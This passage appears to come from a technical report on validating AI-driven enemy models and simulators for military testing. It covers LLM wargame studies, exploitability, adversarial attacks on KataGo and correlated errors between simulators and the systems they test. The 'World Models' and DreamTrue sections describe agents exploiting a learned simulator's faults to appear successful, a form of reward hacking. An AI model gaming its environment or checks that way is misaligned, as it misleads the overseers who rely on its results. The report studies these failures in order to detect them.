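so that the agent gives high probability to the action *a*ᵢ that a person took in each recorded situation *s*ᵢ. Strand, Gorton and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)*, propose imitation and reinforcement learning as alternatives to handwritten opponents, which are often so predictable that instructors have to control them manually. Imitation should reproduce human habits better than a reward for winning does, but they will be the habits of the pilots in the recordings. If those pilots were friendly crews playing the enemy, the agent will learn their idea of the enemy, and the validators will need different exercises to test it.

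### Language models and human experts

Large language models can stand in for human decision-makers in wargames about political and military crises. Because they learn mainly from human writing, we might expect them to behave more like people than an agent trained to win would. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Human vs. Machine* with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised the US president during a fictional crisis near Taiwan, with 21 possible actions over two moves. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated teams in 80 games.

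GPT-3.5 matched the human frequency on 16 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. But a match meant only that the difference was not statistically significant. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, a difference between two frequencies near 50% would have to be about 18 percentage points to be significant. The count also weights every action equally. GPT-3.5 had the most matches, yet it was more likely than the other two models to fire on Chinese vessels.

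GPT-4o's first move made less difference to its second than the human teams' did. Human teams that had de-escalated in the first move acted aggressively in the second 65% of the time, compared with 94% for teams that had been aggressive from the start. For GPT-4o the figures were 86% and 100%. The simulated discussions also contained very little disagreement. Describing every team member as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath" produced no significant difference in the models' actions. This doesn't prove that the descriptions had no effect, but descriptions this extreme should have a large one.

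Later studies are not strict replications, because they changed the game and the participants as well as the models. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with groups of students in four crisis simulations. The models chose the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of first-round decisions, but in only 16% to 33% of second-round decisions. With three to six options per decision, random choice would match 17% to 33% of the time. Only one student group made each decision, so it is unclear how often two groups would have agreed. The models' explanations emphasised cooperation and stability and contained little adversarial reasoning, which is a serious weakness in a simulated enemy.

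*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of simulated nuclear crises, says Lamparth and colleagues found that language models were significantly more aggressive than humans. Lamparth and colleagues concluded only that the models can be more aggressive, depending on the model and the instructions. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which had eight models play a dispute over Greenland, had no human players for comparison and calls for a matched human group as the next step. It also cautions that the models reproduce patterns in their training data about how leaders are expected to behave, rather than the leaders' actual psychology. The experts in Lamparth and colleagues' study played American decision-makers, so even close agreement with them would not have shown that a model could represent Chinese ones.

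### What traces reveal

A trace is a step-by-step record of each agent's actions and the situation at the time. Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, used traces to examine a simulated computer network in which learned defenders faced attackers that followed handwritten rules. They recorded the true state of each of 12 computers before and after every action, so they could see which actions had accomplished anything.

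Between 40% and 45% of the scripted attackers' attempts to gain higher privileges were on computers they already fully controlled. They also tended to repeat failed attacks. The simulator allowed this because repeated break-ins did not seem to alert the defender, but on a real network they might reveal the intruder. A behaviour model is therefore not necessarily realistic just because people wrote it.

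The learned defenders wasted effort too. About 56% of the winning team's actions were attempts to remove an intruder, but fewer than one in 200 of those attempts targeted a computer with an intruder that the action could remove. This would not have been visible in the team's score. Validators could similarly record whether each missile fired by a learned enemy pilot had a realistic chance of reaching its target, and whether the pilot could have known where the target was.

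### Learning only the choice among scripts

Developers can limit strange behaviour by scripting routine actions and training a model only to choose when to use them. Black and Darken (2025), in *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach*, tried a version of this in a simple land-combat simulation. A learned manager sent groups of three units to one of 49 areas on the map, and handwritten rules controlled how the units moved and fought. The manager chose a new area only after all its surviving units had arrived. Each unit's combat script received information only about its assigned area.

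Against a scripted opponent, the hybrid scored 490 on average, compared with −1 for the script alone and −603 for an agent that learned to control individual units. Performance varied with the random starting point of training, and the worst of the five hybrids scored only 13. Black and Darken tested the hybrids with the same random seeds and opponent as in training, and measured only performance.

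The design could still make accreditation easier. Reviewers can read the combat scripts, and an officer can much more easily judge a list of places where the manager sent its forces than thousands of small control movements. Pope and colleagues' dogfighting agent also had two levels, but both were learned, so it had no readable scripts. However, realistic parts can combine into unrealistic behaviour. Toubman's generated models used only professionals' rules and slight variants of them, yet an instructor found some manoeuvres unrealistic.

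### An enemy nobody has fought

Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the Department of the Air Force, said in November 2026 that "adversaries may think differently than we do" and may apply technology differently. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that the service plans to use the same AI tools for both sides and is working with intelligence agencies to understand how adversaries might use AI. Sharing software is reasonable, but training both sides on the same data and rewards may produce a simulated enemy that behaves like the US Air Force.

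Niewood also suggested using AI personas of commanders to represent the fog of war. Lamparth and colleagues' experiment with pacifist and sociopath personas suggests that a persona may not change a model's decisions, although the experiment used much older models. Before relying on a persona of a cautious enemy commander, validators should check that replacing it with a reckless one changes the decisions.

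Expert judgement is a weak referent for such an enemy. An instructor may call a manoeuvre realistic because a well-trained pilot from his own air force would do it, and instructors from the same school may share that bias. The retired general David Deptula pointed out at the same event that China has not recently fought a major regional war that outsiders could observe. When American experts agree about how Chinese pilots would fight, they are therefore partly agreeing on an untested theory.

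The case for using experts anyway is that the alternatives have similar problems. Friendly pilots play the enemy in exercises, doctrine describes what commanders want to happen, and a policy trained to win is not based on how any particular country fights. Experts can also draw on knowledge that nobody has managed to write down as rules. Toubman and four former instructors tried to anchor each point on the rating scale to observable incidents, but found no satisfactory ones and had to rely on the assessors' judgment.

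On balance, experts are more useful for rejecting a learned enemy than for certifying one. An intelligence analyst who knows that a foreign aircraft's radar cannot detect threats behind it can reliably reject a learned pilot that reacts to them, but has much less basis for saying that the pilot's tactics are correct. Analysts should write down what they expect the enemy to do before they see the recordings, as validators do before a live firing. An authority could then accredit the learned pilots for a limited claim, such as that they are competent opponents who stay within the enemy's known equipment and doctrine. A separate test could search for the most dangerous opponent for the aircraft being evaluated.

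## Testing with many learned opponents: diversity and exploitability

Testers who look for the most dangerous opponent use red agents much as software engineers use test cases, to expose faults. Whether an agent resembles a real enemy pilot matters less. A good result is only as convincing as the set of opponents used in the test. If an aircraft defeats four simulated pilots who all attack from behind, testers still do not know how it copes with a head-on attack. The accreditation authority therefore has to judge whether the set of opponents was adequate.

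### Best response and exploitability

Let *u*(π, ρ) be the aircraft's probability of success when it follows policy π and the enemy follows policy ρ. The *best response* to π is the enemy policy that makes this probability as low as possible:

*b*(π) = argmin_ρ *u*(π, ρ).

Game theorists compare the result with the value of the game, *v*\*, which is the success rate that the best possible aircraft policy could guarantee against any enemy. The shortfall is the policy's exploitability:

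*v*\* = max_π min_ρ *u*(π, ρ),  exploitability = *v*\* − *u*(π, *b*(π)).

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the value of the game is 0. A player who chooses each move with probability one third has an exploitability of 0, because no opponent can gain anything on average. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who always chooses paper wins every game.

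Nobody can calculate *v*\* for air combat, so testers need a practical baseline. They can use *ū*(π), the aircraft's average success against the opponents it has already met, and define exploitability as what a specially trained opponent gains over that:

*E*(π) = *ū*(π) − *u*(π, *b*(π)).

The best response is also out of reach in any large game. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, point out that an exact calculation has to work through the whole game, and Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ decision points. They train an attacker instead. Once testers freeze the aircraft's software, it becomes part of the attacker's environment, and ordinary reinforcement learning applies. If training produces an attacker ρ̂, it can do no better than the best response, so

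*ū*(π) − *u*(π, ρ̂) ≤ *E*(π).

A trained attacker gives only a lower bound on exploitability. If it wins, the weakness exists, at least in the simulator, but it may lose either because the aircraft is sound or because the attacker was poorly trained.

Timbers and colleagues measured how much exploitability neural attackers miss in games small enough to solve exactly. The attackers found 94% to 97% of the true exploitability in liar's dice and 86% to 93% in a simplified poker. In chess, an attacker learned to beat an agent trained for 50,000 batches but failed against the same agent trained for 100,000 or more, even though that agent could not beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5. They suspect that the attacker never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. An air force could easily mistake such a failure for proof that an aircraft is robust.

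### Building a population of opponents

The simplest way to produce opponents is self-play, which produced the expert dogfighter AlphaMav0. An agent that fights only its latest copy may cycle through strategies, as if learning paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again. It may also forget how to beat earlier opponents.

A league reduces this problem by keeping frozen copies of past agents as opponents. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, chose difficult opponents more often by giving each opponent a weight of (1 − *w*)ᵖ, where *w* is the fraction of games it won against that opponent. If *p* is 2, an opponent it beats half the time gets 25 times the weight of one it beats 90% of the time. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar scheme. Each side fights the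 newest opponent in half of its training episodes and fights opponents from the frozen pool in the rest. A copy joins the pool only when it performs well enough against the whole opposing pool.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, choose the mixture of opponents more systematically:

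1. Start with one or more policies for each side.
2. Play every policy on one side against every policy on the other, and record the average results in a payoff table.
3. Use the table to calculate a mixture for each side, such as the one that guarantees the best worst-case result.
4. Train a new policy for each side as a best response to the other side's mixture.
5. Add the new policies to the table and repeat.

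In rock-paper-scissors, a population that starts with rock adds paper. The best mixture of those two is paper alone, so the population adds scissors next. With all three, the best mixture is one third of each. Different choices in step 3 reproduce older methods. Putting all the weight on the newest opponent gives iterated best response, and weighting all opponents equally gives fictitious play.

The process should stop when a new best response gains nothing, but in practice each response is limited by its training. *DiffFP* (2025) notes that limited budgets leave under-trained policies in the population, and that adding more policies has diminishing benefits.

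When testers evaluate a finished aircraft, the aircraft stays fixed and they can only add opponents. Each round of training therefore searches for the same best response and may return it again. To expose different weaknesses, testers can vary the starting points, reward new attackers for differing from earlier ones, or block each weakness they find and train again.

### How different the opponents are

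A hundred opponents that all behave the same way test an agent no better than one does. Opponents that share an ancestor are likely to be near-copies of each other. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, draws its league opponents from policies produced in an earlier self-play stage. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) starts its pool with a rule-based expert, which at least gives the pool one member from outside the training process.

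Diversity has two common measures. Behavioural diversity compares what opponents do in the same situations. One simple version averages the difference between their action probabilities over a set of recorded states:

*B*(*i*, *j*) = mean over *s* of ½ Σₐ |ρᵢ(*a*|*s*) − ρⱼ(*a*|*s*)|.

This is 0 for two opponents that always act alike and 1 for two that never choose the same action. Payoff diversity, also called response diversity, compares results. Testers fly *m* different aircraft policies against both opponents and average the differences in success:

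*P*(*i*, *j*) = (1/*m*) Σₖ |*u*(πₖ, ρᵢ) − *u*(πₖ, ρⱼ)|.

Either measure can mislead on its own. An enemy that always turns left and one that always turns right behave very differently, but they may test the aircraft in the same way. Comparing payoffs misses a real difference between enemies if none of the *m* aircraft policies responds to it. A test report should give both measures. The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) cites work on combining them.

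### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

The best-documented search for weaknesses in a strong learned policy targeted KataGo, a Go program that learned by self-play and plays far better than any human. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against a frozen copy. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights (grey-box access).

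The first attacker got KataGo to end the game early, when the scoring rules favoured the attacker. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues blocked this method with a hand-written rule and trained a second attacker, which got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was usually above 99% until shortly before the capture. Yet this attacker was weak enough at Go to lose to human amateurs.

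KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of training games from ring positions, and the original attack stopped working. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against the improved program. They also built a defence by training attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds. The table gives results from both studies. "Positions searched" is how much KataGo looked ahead before each move.

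| KataGo's defence | Attack | Positions searched | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ring | 4,096 | 97% | 14% |
| None | Ring | 10 million | 72% | 14% |
| Training on ring positions | New trick of another kind | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | Under 5% |

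The defences helped. When the nine-round defender searched 4,096 positions, the separately trained attacker won only 4% of games. But a newer KataGo from May 2024, trained on still more attack positions, lost 56% of games to another ring attack while searching 65,536 positions. Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a vision transformer, and a retrained ring attacker beat this version in 78% of games.

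All nine attackers in the series used variants of the ring, with differences that Tseng and colleagues describe as subtle to humans, so a person comparing their games might have counted them as one opponent. Each defender usually beat the attacker it had trained against, but then often lost to the next variant. Opponents that behave almost identically can therefore have very different payoffs, so it is risky to discard some because they look alike.

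### Fighting games, drones and networks

Go is a board game with perfect information, and its best programs learned mainly by playing themselves. Both Go studies suggest that training against a population of opponents might be more robust, but the evidence so far is mixed.

Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) built *FightLadder*, a test platform based on fighting games such as Street Fighter, and included league training and PSRO. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results on that benchmark from a test in which researchers froze the best-rated agent from each method and trained a new attacker against it until the attacker stopped improving. The attacker succeeded 94% of the time against the agent from league training. Population methods still helped somewhat, since an agent with only single-player training was easier to exploit than almost all the others.

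In *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained small drones to chase and evade each other over 13 generations. They scored each training method by the lower of its pursuer's and evader's win rates against the other methods' final drones. Training against only the latest opponent scored 0.27, sampling opponents equally from a population scored 0.40, and sampling difficult opponents more often scored 0.59. The scores fell to 0.15, 0.19 and 0.44 when the starting positions were more varied.

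Oddly, the best method's pursuer was worse at catching a hovering drone. Hovering, circling and figure-of-eight targets shared one difficulty score, so as the pursuer succeeded against the moving targets, it got less practice against the hovering one. Giving hovering its own score restored the skill. A test set that groups opponents too broadly could hide a weakness in the same way. The researchers also flew 42 engagements with real drones. The pursuer caught hovering and circling targets in all ten attempts, but it caught an evader from the equally sampled population in only two of five.

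Low exploitability is not useful if the policy performs badly. In *UC-PSRO*, Jiang (2026) trained a simulated swarm of 25 drones to reach a defended target. The full method, which included PSRO, succeeded in at most 1% of missions, while a simple rule-based controller succeeded in all of them. A specially trained enemy gained almost nothing against the PSRO swarm, but the swarm's success rate was already close to zero and could hardly have fallen further. The experiment used a single consumer graphics card, and longer training might have changed the outcome.

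In computer security, *The MAL Simulator* (Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues, 2026) describes training defenders for a simulated network. The best of them outperformed a handwritten defence when alerts were unreliable, but the learned defenders did significantly worse against a learned attacker.

### When to stop looking

Searching cannot prove that the worst opponent has been found, so testers need to decide in advance when to stop. They can limit the search to a share of the compute that trained the aircraft. The Go experiments suggest that this limit should be generous. After using about 1% of KataGo's training compute, the ring attacker was only beginning to beat KataGo at its lowest search setting, whereas the finished attacker had used 14%. Finding attacks also takes most of the compute needed to make a policy robust. In the nine-round defence, training the attackers took 18 times as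 much compute as training the defenders.

Stopping a test when the attacker no longer improves is less reliable. Three of the nine attackers in that series did poorly against their own defenders, which made those defenders look robust. The final attacker beat all three defenders, and Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck in training. Testers should therefore publish the attacker's success at each stage of its training, including failed runs. As Timbers and colleagues argue, the amount of training an attacker needs is also a useful measure. A policy that can be beaten only by an obscure trick that takes months to find is better than one that anybody can beat, even if both lose every game to their most effective opponent.

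Training several attackers independently offers some protection against one run getting stuck. If ten attackers all fail, the calculation used for the constructed missile firings gives a 95% upper bound of 26% on the chance that another would succeed. Lowering that bound below 5% would take 59 attackers, all failing. If each used as much compute as the ring attacker, together they would need about eight times KataGo's training compute. The bound applies only to attackers produced by the same procedure, so a second team with a different algorithm and different starting points would probably reveal more than another ten runs by the first.

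Human players can try ideas that an algorithm would not reach, but they may also miss a great deal. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had used the ring attack in the three years or so that KataGo had been public before the algorithm found it. A Go expert on the team then learned the attack from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. People seem better at showing that a weakness can be exploited than at establishing that there are none.

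The US Marine Corps has announced a large trial of humans against a learned adversary. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that the online wargames will run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027 and involve drone swarms and carrier strike groups. Service members, government civilians and defence contractors could apply. Strategy Robot developed the AI, which the announcement describes as using game theory to adapt its plans. If players discover a reliable way to beat it, that will be strong evidence of a weakness, but if they don't, the history of KataGo suggests caution about calling it robust, especially if no one also trains an algorithm to attack it.

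### A fifth pilot for the constructed aircraft

In the constructed example, the aircraft flew 250 missions against each of four learned enemy pilots. It succeeded in 92%, 91%, 90% and 87% of them, which gives the 90% average over all 1,000 missions. Validators now freeze the aircraft's software and train a fifth pilot to defeat it. Against that pilot, the aircraft succeeds in 550 of 1,000 new missions. Its exploitability, measured from the 90% average, is therefore at least 35 percentage points, apart from a small sampling error.

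To compare the pilots, the validators also fly two other versions of the aircraft's software against all five. All these results are invented.

| Constructed enemy pilot | Success of current software | Success of older software | Success of a more cautious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| D | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| New attacker | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

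The payoff difference *P* is less than 0.01 between A and B, and 0.11 between A and D. Pilots A, B and C could be near-copies, although comparing their behaviour might still reveal differences. If all five pilots count equally, the aircraft averages 83% and meets the 80% requirement. If A, B and C count as one pilot with an average of 91%, the same results give an overall average of 78% and the aircraft fails.

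The original 90% therefore cannot estimate success in war, because it depends on which opponents the developers trained and how many times they included each kind. The 55% is not a forecast either, because the new attacker practised against an exact copy of the aircraft's software, which a real enemy might never obtain. The attacker may also rely on a fault in the simulator, much as the first Go attacker relied on a scoring rule, so validators should replay its wins with the slower missile model and check that its manoeuvres are possible. Another attacker might do more damage, so 55% is not a guaranteed minimum.

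The two figures are more useful together. If the enemy used the new tactic in a fraction *q* of missions and otherwise fought like the original four opponents, the aircraft's success rate would be 0.90 − 0.35*q*. It would meet its requirement as long as *q* stayed below about 29%. The validators cannot estimate *q* from peacetime data, and an enemy who discovered that the tactic worked would use it more often. The developers could retrain the aircraft to defeat the tactic, but the validators would then have to train another attacker against the new version.

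## Errors shared by the simulator and the system under test

The fifth pilot in the constructed example found the aircraft's weakness by fighting it inside the simulator. A pilot trained that way cannot find a weakness that the simulator leaves out. If the aircraft cannot recognise targets through thin cloud, and the infrared generator never draws thin cloud, the aircraft will pass every simulated mission that thin cloud should have made it fail. This is a *common-mode error*, in which two supposedly separate components go wrong in the same cases because they share a cause.

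### How the two come to share a mistake

The most obvious cause of shared errors is shared training data. Suppose the aircraft's recognition network and the infrared generator both learned from recordings made during one dry summer. The generator cannot render thin cloud convincingly, and the recognition network was not trained on it. The Department of Defense manual's rule against validating a model with its own training data would not prevent this, because nobody has done that here.

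Two contractors may also start from the same pretrained image network without knowing it. If that network is insensitive to the fine texture of camouflage netting, a generator trained to match its features can render the netting on vehicles too smoothly, and a recognition network built on the same features may fail on real netting.

Labelling errors can spread in the same way. If the people labelling the recordings mark an inflatable decoy as a real missile launcher, the generator will sometimes draw the decoy when the simulator requests a launcher. The recognition network was trained on the same labels, so the aircraft attacks the decoy and the simulator counts a success, although the same attack in war would use up a weapon without hitting a launcher.

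Finally, developers may train the aircraft's tactics in the same simulator later used to test them. This is probably the most serious case, since the aircraft may learn behaviour that works only because of the simulator's faults.

### Why shared errors hide failures

Suppose, with constructed figures, that 10% of real missions contain something that defeats the aircraft, and that the simulator leaves out whatever makes a mission difficult in 10% of all missions. When it leaves out the difficulty in a mission that would have defeated the aircraft, the simulated aircraft succeeds and the failure is hidden. Let *p* be the aircraft's real failure rate, *q* the simulator's omission rate and ρ the correlation between the two events. The share of missions with a hidden failure is

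*h* = *pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

With *p* and *q* both at 0.1, this is 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Correlation ρ | Failures seen in 1,000 constructed missions | Failures hidden | Simulated success rate | Real success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 91% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 45 | 55 | 95.5% | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100% | 90% |

All three simulators omit something in 10% of missions, so a validator who measured only that rate would rate them equally. They reproduce 90%, 45% and none of the real failures, and the validator needs those figures to tell them apart.

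If the simulator instead gave the wrong result in a random 10% of missions, it would turn about 90 of the 900 real successes into failures and about 10 of the 100 real failures into successes. The aircraft would then fail about 180 simulated missions and look worse than it is. Engineers would investigate those failures and find that many were spurious, but they would have no reason to investigate a simulated success.

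The damage is limited because hidden failures cannot outnumber the missions in which the simulator omits a difficulty. In the original constructed test, the aircraft succeeded in 900 of 1,000 simulated missions. If the simulator omits difficulties in 10% of missions and has no other errors, the real success rate is about 89% with no correlation and 80% in the worst case, which just meets the requirement. At an omission rate of 11%, the worst case is 79%, and the aircraft could fall short. A very accurate simulator therefore requires less evidence about correlation, but the omission rate must be measured on the missions this aircraft actually flies.

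### What independently written programs showed

Software engineers encountered the problem of shared errors decades ago in N-version programming. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. If the programs fail independently, two of them will rarely fail on the same input.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They used an anti-missile program that determines from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions without discussing the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further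 inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. If version *i* fails with probability *p*ᵢ and the versions are independent, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is

*P* = 1 − Πᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) − Σᵢ *p*ᵢ Πⱼ≠ᵢ(1 − *p*ⱼ).

If separately written versions of a program failed independently, about 127 coincident failures would be expected in a million inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, and eight versions failed together on two of the inputs.

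Some of the shared faults were ordinary geometry mistakes. A program can test whether three points lie on a line by checking whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. One affected version failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input that made the second fail. All the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so separating the teams had not prevented them from making the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson did not conclude that N-version programming was useless, and they cautioned that other applications might give different results.

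They also criticised some engineers' proposal to run two versions on large numbers of inputs and assume that the output was correct whenever the two agreed. This avoids having to work out the right answers, but it counts a fault common to both versions as a pass. The same criticism applies directly to simulators, because an aircraft can pass a test when the simulator has the same blind spot.

### Some inputs are hard for everyone

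The programmers did not need to share anything except the problem. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, let θ(*x*) be the proportion of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input *x*. If two programs come from programmers picked at random and working separately, the chance that both fail on a random input is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

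The first term is the value expected if failures were independent. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

If one input in a hundred is so difficult that half of all programs fail on it, and no program fails on the other 99, the average failure rate is 0.5%. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs. The true figure is 0.01 × 0.5², or 0.25%, a hundred times as high. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000. Under independence, a majority vote among five versions would fail less than once in a billion inputs, but with the variation in difficulty that they assumed, reaching that rate would take 17 versions. On any input where more than half the population fails, adding voters makes a wrong majority more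 likely.

A simulator and an aircraft come from different development processes, so they need two difficulty functions. Let *a*(*x*) be the chance that an aircraft developed in a certain way fails in case *x*, and *s*(*x*) the chance that a simulator developed in a certain way omits the difficulty. The expected rate of hidden failures is then

E[*as*] = E[*a*]E[*s*] + Cov(*a*, *s*).

The covariance is positive if the same cases are hard for both the simulator and the system under test. Thin cloud is hard to generate and hard to recognise objects through, and for learned components both problems get worse when recordings are scarce. The covariance can also be negative. A conventional infrared model that calculates cloud from physics may be accurate in thin cloud but poor at something that gives the aircraft no trouble, such as the texture of vegetation. Such a model could hide fewer failures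 than a learned generator even if its average error were larger.

### Measurements on machine-learning models

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Of 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. When these 48 programs were run on a million inputs, 27 never failed. At least two programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

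Most of the faulty programs mishandled the same two conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of them calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle will contain them. Changing the programming language did not help much. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs had failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

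Redundancy still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while no group of three failed more than 419 times. Voting could correct one program's mistake only when the other two were right.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 349 language models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first set and 60% in the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 13% and 33%. These percentages do not measure how often both models were wrong. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on errors, as did more accurate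 models, even when they came from different companies.

*Error consistency* does measure how often. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give it as

*k* = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp)/(1 − *c*_exp),

where *c*_obs is the fraction of cases in which two models are both right or both wrong, and *c*_exp is the fraction expected by chance from their accuracies. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate agree in this sense in 0.9² + 0.1², or 82% of cases. In the constructed row with a correlation of 0.5, the aircraft and the simulator are both right in 85.5% of missions and both wrong in 5.5%, which makes 91%. So *k* is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues developed a refined version that treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes each model's confidence into account. With it they found that language models' mistakes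 become more similar as the models become more capable.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three language models on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Part of any such correlation comes from outcomes that surprised everybody. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Weak models, as well as shared errors, may have lowered the vote's score.

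All these models learned largely from the same kind of public text, and none of the studies compares a simulator with the system it tests, so the correlations they report cannot be inserted into the formula for hidden failures. The results still make zero a poor default for the correlation, and an authority without its own measurement should check how its conclusion changes at a correlation of 0.5.

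### When the system trains inside the simulator

In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber gave an early demonstration that an agent trained inside a learned simulator can exploit the simulator's errors. They used a version of the video game Doom in which the player tries to dodge monsters' fireballs for as long as possible. They trained a network on recorded play to predict what would happen next, then trained an agent entirely on those predictions. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the predicted monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. It survived for a long time inside the network but did badly in the real game, where those movements had no such effect.

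Ha and Schmidhuber then made the predictions more random by raising a setting called temperature. A moderate increase made the faults harder to exploit, so agents scored lower inside the learned game but higher in the real one. Too much randomness made the learned game too hard to learn from. An evaluator who tested the agents only inside the learned game would have ranked the first agent above those that did better in the real one.

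*DreamTrue* describes a similar recent case in which robot world models showed completed tasks after failed grasps. A policy trained on such predictions could learn that it doesn't need to grasp the object to complete the task.

Training of this kind also undermines the limit on hidden failures. Suppose validators replay recorded flights in the constructed simulator and find that it omits a difficulty in 10% of them. But the aircraft trained in that simulator and learned to stay at ranges where the simulated missile falls short. If it spends 40% of its missions at those ranges, the omission rate across its missions is at least 40%. Validators have to measure *q* on flights that follow the aircraft's tactics and repeat the measurement whenever developers retrain it.

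### Tracing ancestry and separating the teams

The easiest check is to list everything used to build each learned part, in both the simulator and the aircraft: recordings, labels, pretrained networks, and any simulator used for training. The assumption sheets already contain half of this list. Validators can look for shared errors where the same entry appears for both, although a shared entry does not prove a shared error.

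The ancestry of the aircraft's learned components may be harder to trace than that of the simulator's. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, note that the Department of Defense may not have access to the data that companies use for training and testing. Published ancestry can also be incomplete. Kim and colleagues found that two language models from different companies gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, yet the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the models. Eckhardt and Lee's theory also implies that two components with no common ancestor can still fail on the same hard cases.

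A programme can reduce shared causes of error by having another team build the simulator from different data. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, recommend diverse training data, software tools and network designs, sensors from different manufacturers, and a test team independent of the developers. For the constructed aircraft, another contractor could build the infrared scene from recordings made in a different season with a different camera, or from measured surface temperatures and weather data. Knight and Leveson's experiment at two universities suggests that changing the team alone may achieve little, and changing the source of information seems more promising.

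Retraining can undo this work. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that detects attacks on computer networks, which raised its accuracy from 97.7% to 99%. But the retrained version misclassified 784 of the 170,603 test sessions that the old version had classified correctly. Some of these new errors may occur in cases where the old version had compensated for another component's errors.

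### Trying a second simulator

Running the aircraft in a second simulator can expose failures that the first one misses. In the constructed example, 55 failures are hidden. If the second simulator also omitted the difficulty in 10% of them, five or six would stay hidden. If it shared enough with the first to omit the difficulty in 60% of them, 33 would stay hidden. Developers who train tactics in simulation should keep at least one simulator out of training, as they would a set of test data.

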